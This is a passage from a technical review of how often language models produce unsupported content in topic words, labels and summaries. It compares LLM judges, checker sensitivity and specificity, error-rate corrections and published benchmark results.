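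An LLM judge is a language model given the source, the output and instructions for judging. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used a short prompt that defines a hallucination as information the article doesn't support. The judge must give a reason and quote the first unsupported words in the summary, or answer "none". For the pool summary, a good judge should return "swimmers" and explain that inspectors found the cracks. It wouldn't report the claim about who pays, because that isn't the first error. The prompt is enough to decide whether a summary contains any error, but counting errors requires a verdict on every claim.

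Malin and colleagues found that LLM judges usually agree with human ratings better than other automatic methods do. LLM judges are also the easiest to adapt to labels, since the only task is to check whether the documents support the expanded label, such as "These complaints are mainly about medical bills".

### Telling the judge what counts as an error

Some additions are hard to classify, and people as well as models disagree about them. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had experts label 660 summaries by ten language models and gave them three grades for doubtful material:

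- **Questionable**: people may reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- **Benign**: it is clearly a hallucination, but common sense, logic or general knowledge supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- **Unwanted**: it is clearly a hallucination and not benign.

The claim that the council will pay might be "questionable", since councils often pay for repairs to public pools. The claim about swimmers is "unwanted". "Benign" covers many true additions, such as those Cao and colleagues found in BART's summaries.

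These grades can change the results. In FaithBench, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained unwanted material. The figure rises to 62% if questionable material is included, and to 84% if benign material is included too. These percentages don't apply to ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. The experts agreed fairly well when they only had to separate clean summaries from unwanted material (0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but agreement fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class. For labels, benign material should usually count as an error, in line with the cautious view of true additions.

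A judge may also apply a different standard from the one the researcher intended. For their October 2026 audit, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions from three small models. A human annotator marked which answers contained a false statement. Automatic judges, prompted to assess either faithfulness to the reference or factual truth, then compared the answers with short reference answers.

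| Judge and prompt | True answers flagged | False answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, truth | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, truth | 54 | 58 |
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the 499 true answers, largely because they contained correct details that the short references lacked. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same prompt, accepted most such details. The audit counts GPT-5.4's flags as errors because it judged answers by whether they were true. For a label or summary, the question is whether the source supports each detail. By that standard, many of those flags would be correct, and Claude's apparent accuracy would be a concern.

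Valjakka and colleagues also varied the length and structure of the prompts for GPT-5-mini and found that the standard in the prompt mattered but the amount of detail didn't. A prompt for checking labels and summaries should therefore specify whether a true statement that the source doesn't support counts as an error. The checker should also test the judge on a few such cases, because the audit shows that two strong models can interpret the same instruction differently.

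### How accurate the checkers are

A checker's sensitivity is the share of unfaithful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful outputs that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so guessing gives 50%.

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. Atasoy and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,600 news summaries, and the two models agreed with the original human labels 89% and 87% of the time. But people had labelled only 18.4% of the summaries unfaithful, so a program that labelled every summary faithful would have scored 81.6%.

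*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best current results. It compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which pick a verdict from a fixed list and give a probability for each option. Decision models are fast and cheap to run because they don't write any text. In one test, the models checked 2,675 summaries, answers and descriptions of data against their sources. GPT-6 Sol and two of the decision models, jev and pplx, all had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%, but they made very different errors. The last two columns of the table apply their error rates to 1,000 summaries, 50 of them unfaithful.

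| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost of the test | Summaries flagged | Of these, really unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 71.2% | $10.97 | 321 | 47 (15%) |
| jev | 79.4% | 85.6% | $0.22 | 177 | 40 (22%) |
| pplx | 68.5% | 96.8% | $0.09 | 65 | 34 (53%) |

GPT-6 Sol would suit someone who must not miss an error and has time to read 321 summaries. Using pplx would reduce the reading to 65 summaries but miss 16 of the 50 unfaithful ones. Liu and colleagues also found that the decision models' probabilities were overconfident, though less so than those of the GPT-6 models. A verdict with 95% confidence can therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time.

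FaithBench reports much worse results. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 58% balanced accuracy, and GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 45%. The detectors were older, but the scores are also low because Bao and colleagues picked summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. When two detectors disagree about whether a summary is faithful, one of them must be wrong, so this choice pushes accuracy towards 50%. FaithBench therefore measures how detectors do on hard cases and doesn't show how often they fail in general.

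Long sources are a particular problem for labels, because a label may describe hundreds of documents. The closest evidence comes from *LongNovel* (2026), which tested checkers on summaries of long stretches of Chinese and English novels. The models that wrote the summaries made some of the errors, and the researchers had other models plant the rest. Each column below gives balanced accuracy for one source length in tokens.

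| Checker | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50% | 39% | 42% | 31% |

The two longest settings contain only 100 summaries each, so the 95% interval for DeepSeek's 83% at 100,000 tokens runs from 75% to 90%. GPT-5.2's interval of 65% to 82% overlaps with it. The test counts a missing verdict as wrong, which is one way a model can score below 50%. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on the longest texts because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given. Some stronger models flagged a correct sentence and offered the same sentence as the correction, and others treated a change of wording as a change of meaning.

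Splitting a check into small pieces doesn't always help. *LongNovel* also tried matching short segments of each summary with passages of the novel and rejecting the whole summary if any segment failed. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 improved slightly, from 81% to 83%, but the older DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68% to 51%. One likely reason is that false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 64% of faithful summaries with 20 claims.

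The human labels in these tests contain mistakes too. Atasoy and colleagues had two people review cases in which the original label and the two models did not all agree. When the models agreed on an answer that differed from the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. Published figures may therefore understate the accuracy of strong models. But the reviewers, who were two of the paper's authors, saw the models' reasons before deciding, and fluent explanations may have swayed them. Reviewing the cases without seeing the models' verdicts would have been fairer.

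### Correcting a rate for the checker's errors

The share of outputs that a checker flags is not the share that is wrong. Let p be the true error rate. The checker flags some of the unfaithful outputs correctly and some of the faithful ones by mistake, so

flagged share = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

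Suppose that a checker flags 8% of summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimate is

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

In a collection of 1,000 summaries, 40 would be unfaithful, and the checker would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 faithful ones, for a total of 80. The checker would therefore flag twice as many summaries as are actually unfaithful, and 60% of its flags would be false alarms.

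When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. The next table keeps the flagged share at 8% and the sensitivity at 0.80.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.93 | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.97 | 6.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.9% |

Using a published specificity is therefore risky. With GPT-6 Sol's specificity of 0.712 and a flagged share of 8%, the formula gives an impossible estimate of about −32%. A checker who got this result would know that the judge behaves differently on their documents than in the published test. A specificity that is only slightly wrong is more dangerous because the estimate still looks reasonable.

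It is better to measure the judge's accuracy on the same kind of documents, with the same prompt and definition of an error. People should label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs to be fairly large, since even with 100 faithful summaries, an estimated specificity of 0.95 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because if 4% of summaries are unfaithful, a random sample of 500 contains only about 20 unfaithful ones.

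Another option avoids both numbers. The checker draws one random sample from the flagged outputs and another from the rest, has people read both, and combines the results:

true rate = (flagged share · share wrong among flagged) + (unflagged share · share wrong among unflagged)

In the example above, 40% of the flagged summaries and about 0.9% of the unflagged ones are wrong. The estimated overall error rate is 0.08 · 0.40 + 0.92 · 0.009, or about 4%. Reading the unflagged sample is tedious because it contains so few errors, but it is needed to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

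## How often topic words and labels depart from the documents

Published error rates for topic words and labels written by language models range from zero to 68%. Much of this variation arises because researchers gave the models different tasks and counted different things as errors. The closest figure to a rate for ordinary use comes from Doi and colleagues (2024), whose news texts supplied "dorffiefskee" and many of the other examples above.

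### Topic words from tweets, news and programming questions

Doi and colleagues used three collections of short texts: 2,000 tweets, 11,000 Google News texts and 19,000 question titles from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. After cleaning, the texts averaged about five words each. The team gave them to the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 1,000. They used either the parallel prompts, which merge the batches' topics, or the sequential prompts, which pass topics from one batch to the next. They asked for 5 or 15 topics of five words each and averaged the results of five runs for each setting.

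The table gives the share of topic words that did not occur in the cleaned texts, which is 100% minus the word presence score.

| Model and prompts | Tweets, 5 topics | Tweets, 15 topics | News, 5 topics | News, 15 topics | Stack Overflow, 5 topics | Stack Overflow, 15 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, parallel | 0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, sequential | 1.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 0.6% |
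| GPT-4, parallel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, sequential | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |

In 22 of the 24 settings, fewer than 5% of the topic words were absent, and in ten settings none were. Across all settings, roughly 140 of 6,000 topic words were absent, or 2.3%.

GPT-4 had both the lowest and the highest rates of words absent from the documents. It wrote about 2 such words in 1,500 with parallel prompts and about 75 with sequential prompts. The difference was smaller for GPT-3.5, which wrote about 24 with parallel prompts and 37 with sequential ones. Knowing only which model wrote a list of topics is therefore little help in predicting its error rate.

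One possible reason is that the sequential prompts include an instruction to keep the previous topics as far as possible, so an absent word from an early batch can remain in the final list. The Stack Overflow titles filled 19 batches, so GPT-4 had many chances to add such a word. The merging prompt instead favours topics that came up often, which should remove most words invented in only one batch. Doi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they noticed that sequential prompts changed the topics very little. In one example with tweets, the final list differed from the first batch's list by a single word, "security" instead of "setting". The explanation does not account for GPT-3.5, which wrote almost no absent words for Stack Overflow with the same prompts.

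The 11.7% (about 44 of 375 words) may also overstate the problem, because GPT-4 repeated words across topics in these runs, so one absent word could have counted several times. The paper lists examples of absent words only for the news texts, so it's unclear whether the absent Stack Overflow words were harmless programming terms. TSCTM, the neural topic model, reached 11.2% on the same titles after training on copies with synonyms swapped in.

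Smaller batches made no clear difference to the share of absent words. In a preliminary test with GPT-3.5 and five topics, parallel prompts produced no absent words with batches of 250, 500 or 1,000 texts, and sequential prompts produced 0.8% to 2.4% absent words. The paper labels these results as coming from the news texts, but they are probably from the tweets, because the presence scores for batches of 1,000 match its main results for the tweets.

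The results cover only models that could follow the prompt. Doi and colleagues also tried two versions of Llama 2, but neither kept to the required format. One returned labels such as "Sports and Injuries" instead of lists of five words.

### How many absent words were names or non-words

Most of the absent words in the news topics were synonyms or related words, but Doi and colleagues did not publish a count of each kind. Of their 20 examples for GPT-3.5, they marked four as names or non-words: "broncos" (probably a false alarm), "gree", "watson" and "dorffiefskee". They did not mark "france", which is also a name.

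GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 topic words for the news texts, and about 42 of them were absent from the texts. If each of the four marked words appeared once, names and non-words absent from the texts made up 0.4% of the topic words. If the 20 examples are typical of all 42 absent words, the share is about 0.8%. Both are rough estimates for one model from 2024 and one collection of news texts, and the examples may not be a random selection.

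Topics can contain few absent words and still fail to describe much of the collection. When GPT-4 and LDA each produced 15 topics from the tweets, 40% of the tweets contained at least one of GPT-4's topic words, compared with 56% for LDA's. Doi and colleagues suspect that the language models took a shortcut by concentrating on part of the texts.

### When the prompt names a subject

People often want topics on one subject only. Doi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this task using the 500 newsgroup posts mentioned earlier. The posts were about 147 words each after cleaning, much longer than the other texts. The prompt asked for five topics, either on any subject or only on computers, politics or science.

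| Subject named in the prompt | Posts on that subject | Absent topic words |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% |
| Computers | 126 | 4.1% |
| Politics | 77 | 6.4% |
| Science | 57 | 10.5% |

The word presence score fell from 0.968 without a subject to 0.959, 0.936 and 0.895 with one. Each score is based on 125 words, so about four words were absent without a subject, compared with about five, eight and thirteen with one. The difference between no subject and computers is a single word and could easily be due to chance, but the difference for science is less likely to be.

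The rate rose as the number of relevant posts fell, possibly because a model that must produce five science topics from 57 posts runs short of material and fills the gaps with words typical of science in general. Three subjects are too few to establish a pattern.

The team also gave GPT-4 prompts that contained only the posts on the chosen subject. Its topic words then appeared in 88% of the science posts, compared with 77% when it had to pick those posts out of all 500, which is a good reason to filter the documents before asking for topics. Filtering may also reduce absent words, but the paper doesn't give presence scores for the filtered prompts.

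### Asking for a topic that is not there

Mu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Topic Granularity and Hallucination in Large Language Models for Topic Modelling*, asked models for topics that the documents did not contain. They gave four models 100 sports posts from the same newsgroup collection and asked for topics about COVID-19 in each. The posts date from the 1990s, so none can be about COVID-19. In other tests, they asked for topics about vehicles. The prompt told the models to answer "No related topics" if there were none, which was the right answer every time.

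The researchers sorted the answers by hand into three groups. Some followed the instruction. Others did not follow it but described the post, for example by naming a sport. The rest were topics unrelated to the post, and the researchers counted only these as hallucinations. In half of the tests, the prompt also included example topics, such as "Side effects" for COVID-19.

| Model | COVID-19, with examples | COVID-19, no examples | Vehicles, with examples | Vehicles, no examples |
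|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 13% | 9% | 2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14% | 49% | 3% | 11% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 29% | 68% | 1% | 2% |

GPT-3.5 almost always gave the right answer. The open models had low hallucination rates in some cases, but this did not mean they answered correctly. When the subject was vehicles and there were no examples, Mistral-7B hallucinated in 2% of cases and described the post in the other 98%, so it never gave the right answer. When asked for COVID-19 topics without examples, it invented them for 36% of posts about computers and 46% of posts about politics.

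These rates measure something different from those of Doi and colleagues. Mu and colleagues tested whether a model reports finding nothing when asked for something the posts don't contain. An ordinary labelling prompt asks what the documents are about, which always has an answer. The tests by Mu and colleagues also count one answer per post instead of single words, and harmless synonyms don't affect the results. The figure of 68% therefore doesn't mean that LLaMA-2 13B invents two thirds of its labels in normal use.

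The tests are relevant to anyone who checks every document in a collection against a fixed list of subjects, for instance to find each complaint that mentions refunds. Most of the documents may contain nothing on a given subject, and a model that can't mark a subject as absent will label some of them falsely.

Even when Mu and colleagues asked for topics that matched the posts and supplied examples, the small model Mistral-7B gave a suitable topic for all of the computer posts but only 68% of the sports posts and 28% of the politics posts. The paper reports 100% in all three groups for the same requests without examples, but this figure is an assumption.

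### What small words do to a label's score

Labels are phrases, so they contain words that lists of topic words usually lack. Shakeel and colleagues measured how many label words were absent from each topic's representative documents in their farming collection. The share was 10% for Flan-T5-small, a model with only 77 million parameters, and 13% for a compressed version of Mistral-7B.

These rates are higher than most of those for topic words, but that doesn't show that labels are less reliable. A label is supposed to generalise, and this test searched only a few documents per topic instead of the whole collection.

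Grammatical words push the rates the other way. Of the ten most frequent labels that the paper lists, six contain "and", such as "Food Security and Climate Change". These ten labels have 41 words if a program splits them at spaces, and six of the words, or 15%, are "and". Almost any English article contains "and", so it counts as present while telling the checker nothing about the label. If a share f of the label words are grammatical and all of them count as present, the absent share of the remaining words is

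absent share without grammatical words = absent share / (1 − f)

With f at 15%, Mistral-7B's rate rises from 13% to about 15% and Flan-T5-small's from 10% to about 12%. The effect is larger on a single short label. If "Models" were the only absent word in "Tractor Engines and Models", the label would score 75% with "and" counted and 67% without it.

Annotators rated both models' labels for ten topics on a five-point scale and preferred those from the model with the lower presence score.

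| Model | Word presence | Relevance | Abstraction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | 0.90 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Flan-T5-small often reused phrases from the source, which raises presence but makes the labels clumsy. A 0.03 difference in presence is therefore no reason to choose one model over another. Shakeel and colleagues conclude from the ratings that both models avoided factual hallucinations, but ten topics are too few to show that.

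### GPT-5 and the limits of a word search

In *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis*, Boissier, Sen and Rychkova (2026) gave GPT-5 prompts modelled on the parallel method of Doi and colleagues, using 40 research papers and eight courses on the programming language PHP as the documents. GPT-5 always returned the requested number of topics and words, but they did not count how many of the words were absent from the documents.

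Counting the topic words absent from the courses would have been difficult because the courses were in French and GPT-5 wrote its topic words in English. A simple search would not find "loops" even if a whole chapter dealt with loops, but it would find "installation" and "configuration", which are spelled the same in both languages. Anyone checking a mixed-language collection has to translate either the topic words or the documents first, or ask the model to answer in the language of the documents.

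GPT-5's topics for the courses also read like a syllabus, from installation and syntax to advanced tools. Several of its words, including "validation" and "REST", did not appear in the topics from CREA, a method that groups terms by the documents they occur in. GPT-5 may have found these words in the courses, or it may have added them because PHP courses normally cover them. Boissier and colleagues compared the two sets of topics with each other but not with the courses, so their results don't show which happened.

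The researchers also had GPT-5 label CREA's groups of terms. With the strictest settings, each group contained only two to four terms. GPT-5 still wrote a label and description for every group, but the researchers found the descriptions meaningless. The open models in the COVID-19 tests also gave answers when they had too little information.

### Do the documents fit the topic?

Other recent work checks whether each document belongs under its topic. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation*, filled a single prompt with as many *New York Times* texts of about 30 to 50 words as the model could take. For every topic, the model wrote a summary, keywords and the exact titles of some source texts. A search program then assigned each text to the topic that matched it best, and another language model judged whether the text belonged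 there.

| Model | Texts that did not fit their topic |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 21.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.3% |

By the same measure, 68.6% of the texts did not fit the topics from BERTopic, even though its topic words come from the documents.

The rates in the table mix several kinds of failure. The search program may have picked the wrong topic when a better one was available. It also had to give every text a topic, even if none was suitable. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, 12 of 48 texts fit none of the six topics, so no method could have assigned more than 75% correctly. The rates could also miss errors, because a topic summary that names the wrong country might still fit most of its texts well enough to pass.

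Xu and colleagues also scored how well the texts each model listed under its topics matched those topics. DeepSeek-v3.1 scored highest, at 0.53, although it had the second-worst result in the table above. GPT-5.3 scored 0.39. The paper describes the score only in general terms, without a formula, so the score can't serve as an error rate.

Their data on position are more useful to a checker. Of the 555 texts that GPT-5.3 listed under its topics, 77% came from the first 30% of the prompt, compared with 39% for Claude Sonnet 4. So some newer models may still take the shortcut that Doi and colleagues suspected in 2024, and their topics can fit the beginning of a collection better than the end. A sample for checking should include some documents from the end of the prompt.

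In *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries*, 23 experts rated 39 topics that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, had found in software developers' answers to two surveys. On average, they judged that 8% of the topics from one survey and 6% from the other were understandable but did not fit the survey question.

The experts compared the topics with the question, not with the answers, so this comparison also doesn't test whether the answers support the topics. One question was why developers had not updated a broken link, and many replied that their link worked. "Still Working" is a faithful topic for those replies, but it doesn't answer the question. For that question, 16% of the topics did not fit. An invented reason that sounded plausible would have passed. The paper cites Doi and colleagues' finding that absent words are rare but has no count of its own.

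Such rates can depend heavily on which language model acts as the judge. In *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, Tan and D'Souza (2025) tested older topic models and asked three small language models which of a topic's ten words were irrelevant to a document assigned to it. Given the same 50 BERTopic topics and the same newsgroup posts, Mistral flagged an average of 4.9 of the ten words, Llama 7.4 and Qwen 9.8. The rate also depends on whether words are judged against a group of documents or a single one. "Hockey" may be an excellent word for a group of sports posts but irrelevant to one post in it about baseball.

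None of these studies of newer models counts invented names, imported names or non-words separately. The only direct evidence of them in topic words is still the short list of examples from GPT-3.5. Anyone checking a current model has to measure the rate on their own documents.

### The published rates side by side

Rates with different units or definitions can't be ranked against each other. A range in a row covers all the tests described above for that model and prompt.

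| Model | Source and year | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Doi and colleagues, 2024 | Topic word | Absent from the cleaned texts | 0–4.8% |
| GPT-4, parallel prompts | Doi and colleagues, 2024 | Topic word | Absent from the cleaned texts | 0–0.5% |
| GPT-4, sequential prompts | Doi and colleagues, 2024 | Topic word | Absent from the cleaned texts | 0–11.7% |
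| GPT-4, subject named in the prompt | Doi and colleagues, 2024 | Topic word | Absent from the cleaned texts | 4.1–10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Mu and colleagues, 2024 | Answer about one post | Unrelated topic when the requested one was missing | 0–1% |
| Mistral-7B | Mu and colleagues, 2024 | Answer about one post | Unrelated topic when the requested one was missing | 0–46% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Mu and colleagues, 2024 | Answer about one post | Unrelated topic when the requested one was missing | 3–49% |
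| LLaMA-2 13B | Mu and colleagues, 2024 | Answer about one post | Unrelated topic when the requested one was missing | 1–68% |
| GPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4 | Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Document | Does not fit its assigned topic, according to an LLM judge | 5.6–8.6% |
| Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-v3.1, Llama 4 Maverick | Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Document | Does not fit its assigned topic, according to an LLM judge | 13.8–30.3% |
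| Flan-T5-small | Shakeel and colleagues, 2026 | Label word, including "and" | Absent from the topic's representative documents | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, compressed | Shakeel and colleagues, 2026 | Label word, including "and" | Absent from the topic's representative documents | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries*, 2026 | Topic, rated by experts | Understandable but does not fit the survey question | 6–8% |

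## How often summaries contain unsupported content

Published error rates for summaries vary even more than those for topic words, from under 1% to 79%. A summary contains many statements, so researchers must choose whether to count summaries, sentences or names. They must also decide whether added information that is true, or a remark that is irrelevant, is an error.

### Early rates

For *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues paid online workers to look for factual errors in summaries by the best systems of the time. They found that errors were frequent, especially in systems that reworded the source more. Estimates from those years were that up to 30% of summaries contained errors.

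A year later, Maynez and colleagues reported much higher rates. Four systems wrote one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and three annotators marked any words that misrepresented the article or had no support in it. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three annotators marked the same word. By this rule, 73–79% of the systems' summaries were unfaithful, but so were 76.9% of the sentences that BBC journalists wrote for the same articles.

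The journalists' rate is so high because XSum's summaries are the opening sentences of the stories, which often contain facts that don't appear in the rest of the story. The systems misrepresented the article in 17–20% of summaries, compared with 7% for the journalists.

The annotators confirmed only 3–11% of each system's unfaithful summaries as true, whereas Cao and colleagues later found that about half of the names, dates and numbers that BART added were true. BART was a newer model, but the share was also higher because Cao's team judged each item separately, whereas one false word makes a whole summary false.

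### Newer models and a new test set

Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents, has publicly ranked models since 2023. For the August 2025 version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, models summarised 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Their median length was about 217 words (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, checked each summary for content that the document did not support. Across the 831 documents that every model summarised, HHEM flagged between 0.6% and 29.9% of summaries, depending on the model.

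By then many of the models scored too close together for the test to tell them apart. GPT-5 scored 1.4% at its high reasoning setting and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 1.9%, a difference of about four summaries. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than both, at 4.2%.

In late 2025 Vectara introduced a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for a processor. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

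| Model | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning) to 4.9% (minimal) | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

The rates at least doubled for three models but hardly changed for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose rate became the lowest in the ranking. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones could score quite differently.

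Vectara changed the prompt as well as the articles. The new prompt forbids models to infer anything or use their own knowledge, and it limits the summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara also now calculates each model's rate only from the articles that model summarised, so a model can lower its rate by refusing difficult ones. The ranking therefore also gives the share of articles each model summarised.

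Vectara does not explain why several strong reasoning models did badly. They may draw more conclusions from the text, which the prompt forbids even when the conclusions are correct.

Second-hand reports of these figures can be unreliable. Lenz, a fact-checking website, quotes a March 2026 blog post that gives a rate of "~10-15%" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and describes the test as using short documents. Two versions of that model had scored 1.1% and 2.6% on Vectara's short documents. The post probably combines new rates with a description of the old test.

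### The same models under another checker

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, built a second checker called FaithJudge. It is an LLM judge that checks a summary using other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the errors. The articles come from FaithBench, the collection of deliberately difficult cases. FaithJudge also checks answers to questions and overviews written from structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for twelve models, six of which appear here beside their old leaderboard rates.

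| Model | HHEM, old test set | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

DeepSeek-R1-0528 ranks worst of the six models in one column and best in the other. The columns differ in both documents and checker, so the table can't show which caused the change. HHEM's weaknesses may have contributed, since its open version averaged only 66% balanced accuracy on whole summaries across four datasets. A model's position in one ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on other documents.

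### Summaries of several documents

People who summarise a collection usually need one summary of many documents, which the tests above don't cover. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B on this task. Their most quoted result is that up to 75% of the summaries' content was "hallucinated".

The documents came from SummHay, a collection made for an earlier study. It contains 500 news articles and 500 conversations of about 750 words each. GPT-4o wrote them from lists of facts, such as Foot Locker's sales in one quarter or a patient's description of worsening symptoms, so the researchers had a reference list of the facts in each document.

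They grouped the documents into sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. For each set, a model received a subtopic and had to summarise what the documents contained about it as a list of bullet points. The prompt did not specify how many points to write. GPT-4o-mini then compared every point with the reference facts on that subtopic. The rate for one summary is

hallucination rate = (points that match no reference fact) / (all points)

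and the published figures are averages over many summaries.

The average rate of unsupported content ranged from 20% to 45% in summaries of news and from 52% to 75% in summaries of conversations. For most models, the number of documents changed the rate by no more than five percentage points, although Gemini's rose by up to ten. But with more documents, the summaries missed a larger share of the reference facts.

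In a second version of the task, models had to report only information that at least two documents shared. They wrote shorter summaries, but the average hallucination rate rose by about 10% for news and 4% for conversations.

### How 75% and 0–9% can both be right

Two of the researchers also read more than 700 points alongside the source documents, using only sets of two documents because longer ones are hard to check by hand. They sorted the errors into four kinds:

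- **Pedantic**: correct but uninformative, such as a reworded subtopic, a closing "takeaway" or needless background.
- **Instruction inconsistency**: off the subtopic, repeated or, in the second version of the task, not shared between documents.
- **Context inconsistency**: a distorted version of something in the documents, such as one person's opinion presented as a general fact.
- **Fabrication**: contradicted by the documents or missing from them.

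The table gives the results for news when the prompt asked for everything on a subtopic. One point can have several errors, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Wrong points | Pedantic | Instruction | Context | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
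| Qwen 2 72B | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

Of the two headline figures, the 75% is a share of all the points in summaries of conversations, while the 0–9% is a share of only the wrong points in summaries of news.

The automatic check counts a point as hallucinated if it isn't on the reference list, even if the documents support it. In an invented example, a model summarizes two conversations between a doctor and a patient, with "symptoms" as the subtopic. The reference list has two facts: the symptoms have got worse over several days, and the patient rates them 7 out of 10. The model writes eight points, all supported by the conversations. Two match the facts on the list. The other six don't, such as the points that the two people discussed symptoms and that they booked another appointment, so the hallucination rate is 75%.

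Short reference lists raise the measured rate of unsupported content. Sets of two conversations had an average of 2.0 reference facts per subtopic, compared with 5.2 for sets of two news articles. If a model covered every fact in a separate point and added six extra points, 75% of its points would count as unsupported for the conversations and 54% for the news. Belem and colleagues suggest the gap may also arise because the news articles are about well-known companies and people, while the conversations depend more on context.

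The researchers counted partial matches as correct. Treating them differently changed the results by about 30% for conversations but by less than 5% for news.

Under the even stricter definition in the second version of the task, a point that only one document supports counts as an error, even if it is accurate. Such points made up 59–67% of the errors that the researchers found by hand in the news summaries.

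The low fabrication figure understates how much content is unsupported, because distorted statements are unsupported too. The percentages in the table correspond to about 7 fabrications and 49 distortions among 218 wrong points, or roughly a quarter in total. The automatic check rejected 20–45% of news points. If a quarter of those were really unfaithful, the rate would be about 5–12% of all news points. This estimate is rough because the automatic check and the human readers did not always reject the same points.

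The hand check has limits. The readers were among the paper's authors, although two other authors also labelled 50 examples for each kind of error, drawn from news and conversations. On average, at least three of the four agreed on 81% of the examples. The team also notes that fabrications are hard to spot because they often change the wording only slightly.

### When the documents do not discuss the subtopic

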